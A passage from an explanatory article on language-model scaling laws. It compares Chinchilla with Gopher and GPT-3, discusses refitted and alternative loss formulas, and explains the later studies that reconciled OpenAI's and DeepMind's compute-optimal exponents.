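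Other kinds of data can depart further from equal scaling. A 2026 study by Shengbang Tong and others, also in that list, trained models on text, images and video and found exponents of 0.47 and 0.53 for language but 0.37 and 0.63 for vision. With a thousand times more compute, the best ratio would therefore rise sixfold for vision and about 1.5-fold for language. Equal scaling is a fair approximation for most text models in the list, but their exponents still differ enough that a ratio measured at a small budget can be far from the best one at a large budget.

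The choice of formula can matter even more than the choice of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla formula is wrong to treat the effects of model size and data as separate. In their measurements, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Their formula adds one more constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

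When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. For any positive k, the loss is lowest where the expression in brackets is lowest, so the equation for the best ratio is the same as before. But fitting the new formula to the same runs produces different values of A, B, α and β, and so a different ratio. Videau and colleagues found that the gap between the two formulas' best ratios grows with compute, reaching a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest current models. Their formula followed the measured ratios more closely.

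A gap that large mostly shows the risk of extrapolating, since the runs used for the fits took at most 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than a hundredth of Gopher's budget. How much better the new formula predicts loss also depends on the dataset. On three large runs from Meta's own experiments, its average error was 0.7%, versus 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. On seven large runs from Farseer, an earlier public dataset, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.3% and 2.5%.

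## Did Chinchilla show that GPT-3 and Gopher were undertrained?

DeepMind directly tested whether Gopher was undertrained by training a smaller model on more text with about the same compute. The claim that GPT-3 was undertrained is an inference from the scaling trend. In both cases, "undertrained" means only that a smaller model trained on more tokens would have had a lower loss for the same training compute.

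### The test against Gopher

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and DeepMind trained it on more than four times as many tokens. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. It has 70 billion parameters, the top of DeepMind's predicted range, which started at 40 billion.

The table shows some of the results that Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2022.

| Test | What it measures | Chinchilla | Gopher |
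|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions, answered from memory | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense completion of a text | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |

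On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in 2 and worse in 4 (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). Its average was already above the 63.4% that a group of 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 62 tasks. The gains were large in reading comprehension and factual knowledge but small in common sense, and the two models tied at 81.8% on PIQA, a common-sense test.

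Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on four of the five tests where the paper gives comparable scores, although MT-NLG's training took nearly 50% more compute by the 6ND formula.

### What else changed between the two models

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, performed better than Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once and trained no other models at that scale, so the comparison can't show that 20 tokens per parameter is better than 10 or 40.

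The team also changed the training setup. They replaced Gopher's optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, with a variant: Gopher used Adam and Chinchilla used AdamW. Chinchilla's training software kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters. The new tokenizer shared 94% of its vocabulary with the old one but handled mathematics and chemistry better. The share of books in the data mix rose from 27% to 30%, and the share of web pages fell slightly.

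DeepMind tested the first two changes on small models. At 680 million parameters, the Chinchilla setup clearly beat the Gopher setup, and AdamW also beat Adam at 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. So some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from the better setup, but the paper doesn't estimate how much, and it has no separate tests of the tokenizer or the data mix. A cleaner experiment would have been to train a 280-billion-parameter model with the new setup, but that would have taken about as much compute as training Gopher again.

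Another concern is leakage, because some test passages may also be in the training text, and Chinchilla processed over four times as much of it as Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues were cautious about the language-modelling results for this reason, and put more weight on tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench. Chinchilla's biggest gain over Gopher on the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text, was on Project Gutenberg books, where the loss was 16% lower. Going by the published proportions, Chinchilla trained on about three-quarters of the books in MassiveText, and Gopher on about 14%. Overlap could explain part of that gain, but so could more training on books in general.

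### Cleaner evidence at a smaller scale

DeepMind's comparison of two models trained with 10^21 FLOPs each avoids most of these problems. The models had the same proportions, batch size and peak learning rate. The one with 2.80 billion parameters, trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, performed better than the one with 4.74 billion, trained on about 7.

Both ratios are far above GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter, so this is better evidence against OpenAI's rule than it is that GPT-3 was undertrained. The IsoFLOP profiles are closer to GPT-3's case, because models that were too large for their compute budget did worse at all nine budgets.

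Sardana, Portes and colleagues at Databricks found a similar pattern in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). They trained 47 models with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and training with fewer than 20 used compute less efficiently.

### How large a gain does the formula predict?

The loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of Chinchilla's lead should come from model size and the amount of training data alone. The losses below are calculated, not measured, and they extrapolate well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. The last row shows a model trained with GPT-3's compute and 20 tokens per parameter.

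| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| GPT-3's compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.99 |

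Nearly three-quarters of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from limited data, while Chinchilla's is split about evenly between limited data and limited model size. Gopher's loss is 0.026 nats, or 1.3%, higher than Chinchilla's, and at this scale even small reductions take a lot of compute. According to the same formula, a model that balanced size and data well could reach Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

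The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than the gap, but E is the same for both models and cancels out. The errors in the other constants don't cancel, so the gap is still uncertain.

Chinchilla improved on Gopher by more than the loss formula predicted. Its loss per byte on the web pages in the Pile was 3.5% lower than Gopher's, while the formula with DeepMind's unrounded constants predicts a 2.4% reduction. The comparison is loose because the formula describes loss on MassiveText, but we would expect a larger gain if the new optimiser and the other changes helped too.

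*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a similar calculation to work out how much compute a developer saves by switching from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's. Because such calculations assume that the Chinchilla formula is true, they show how much waste it implies but are not evidence for it.

### Applying the rule to GPT-3

By the 6ND formula, GPT-3's training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for that budget is

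N = √(3.15 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters,

with about 1 trillion training tokens. The refitted formula implies that a model with these proportions could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute. Its constants come from DeepMind's data and tokenizer, though, so they are only a rough guide to a model trained on OpenAI's.

GPT-3 would count as undertrained even if the best ratio were well below 20 tokens per parameter. It was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, so it was too large for its compute budget if the best ratio was anything higher. Even at Komatsuzaki's ratio of 5, the same compute would have suited a model with about 102 billion parameters trained on 512 billion tokens.

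But Hoffmann and colleagues did not retrain GPT-3 at the smaller size, so they never tested this directly. Chinchilla's much higher MMLU score (67.6%, against 43.9% for GPT-3) doesn't test it either, because Chinchilla had nearly twice the compute and different training data. Gopher had even fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-3 and still scored 60.0%, so most of the difference between GPT-3 and Chinchilla on this test must be due to something other than tokens per parameter.

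### Why developers now train past the ratio

"Undertrained" here refers only to the use of training compute, but running a model also takes compute, and a smaller model needs less. Sardana and colleagues include this compute by counting two operations per parameter for every token the model processes in use. They calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens can save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho et al. 2026) found that the case for small models is even stronger when a model makes many attempts at each question, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. In the Databricks experiments, more training was still lowering the loss of a 150-million-parameter model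 at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although more slowly than formulas fitted at ordinary ratios predicted. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi et al. 2026) collected the ratios for 257 models. For ordinary (dense) models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion and 210 from 10 to 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it was 1,640 per active parameter.

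### Why OpenAI's study pointed the other way

If OpenAI's rule had been right, GPT-3 would have been too small for its compute budget. The case that it was undertrained is therefore stronger if there is a good explanation for why OpenAI's result differed from Chinchilla's.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with OpenAI mainly to OpenAI's use of a single learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long. This made training on less text look worse than it was. They also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

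Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, pointed out that DeepMind had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes which model size is best. To find out why OpenAI's and DeepMind's results differed, Porian's team recreated OpenAI's result and then corrected one feature at a time, using over 900 training runs. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets: OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's data, and RefinedWeb, which resembles DeepMind's web pages.

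| Setup | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88, which OpenAI lowered to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but left the first two errors in place, they got 0.72, so their explanation also accounts for OpenAI's adjusted figure.

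The first correction is to count the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. OpenAI left it out of both the model's size and its compute. This omits 8% of the parameters in the largest model but 94% in the smallest. Leaving out part of a model reduces its size and its compute by the same factor, so on a logarithmic plot of best size against compute, the small models move far down and equally far to the left, while the large models hardly move. This makes the line through all of them steeper, which raises the exponent, because the exponent is the line's slope.

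Warmup had a similar effect. OpenAI raised the learning rate over the first 1.57 billion tokens of every run, regardless of model size. For small models, this warmup was at least as long as the best training run, so they had to train on extra tokens to get past it. This inflated the best number of tokens at small budgets, so that number seemed to grow slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

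Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the change DeepMind emphasised in its explanation, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final step was to choose the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. OpenAI's large batches had left the small models with only a few hundred updates. With these settings tuned, the exponent was about 0.5 even at a constant learning rate, and the predicted best size for Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. On RefinedWeb, the best number of tokens per parameter stayed between 14 and 16 across the budgets tested, whereas with OpenAI's method it had ranged from 8 to 1,536.

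DeepMind was still right that learning rate decay affects a model's quality. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially, especially at larger compute budgets, but had little effect on the best split between model size and training data.

Their study has two main limits. The runs were much smaller than DeepMind's, and the team tuned the optimiser on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They checked for this bias and concluded that it was probably small. How much of the error each correction explains may also depend on the order of the corrections. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) repeats their explanation in a survey of scaling exponents, listing compute counting, warmup and optimiser tuning as the three causes.

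Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started with the Chinchilla loss formula and asked what exponent OpenAI's method would have found if that formula were true. OpenAI had counted parameters without the embeddings, so they needed a way to convert between the two counts. From DeepMind's list of models they estimated

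total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N here leaves out the embeddings. The cube root arises because embeddings grow in proportion to a model's width, while the other parameters grow roughly with the cube of the width. A model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embeddings. With 1 billion other parameters, the embeddings add less than 5%.

Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Giving each training length its own decay schedule, as DeepMind had done, raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation implied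 it should fall.

Both studies support DeepMind's exponent of about 0.5. They find that the largest source of error was an incomplete count of parameters or compute in small models, and that learning rate decay mattered little. Pearce and Song argue that embeddings are useful and belong in the parameter count, while Porian and colleagues emphasize that the last layer takes a lot of compute and the embeddings take almost none. The last layer and the embeddings shared the same parameters in OpenAI's models, so the two corrections are nearly the same.

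The larger disagreement is about whether other differences mattered. Pearce and Song can explain roughly the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 by parameter counting and small scale, and they treat other differences as minor. Porian and colleagues start from OpenAI's raw 0.88 and find that warmup and optimiser tuning also made a substantial difference. Their evidence on this point is stronger, because they tested warmup directly and used about a thousand times as much compute.

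Under either explanation, the errors shrink as models grow. In a model the size of GPT-3, embeddings are well under 1% of the parameters, and a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens is a tiny part of the training run. OpenAI's exponent came from models small enough for these errors to matter, so it was unreliable for predicting the best model size at GPT-3's scale.
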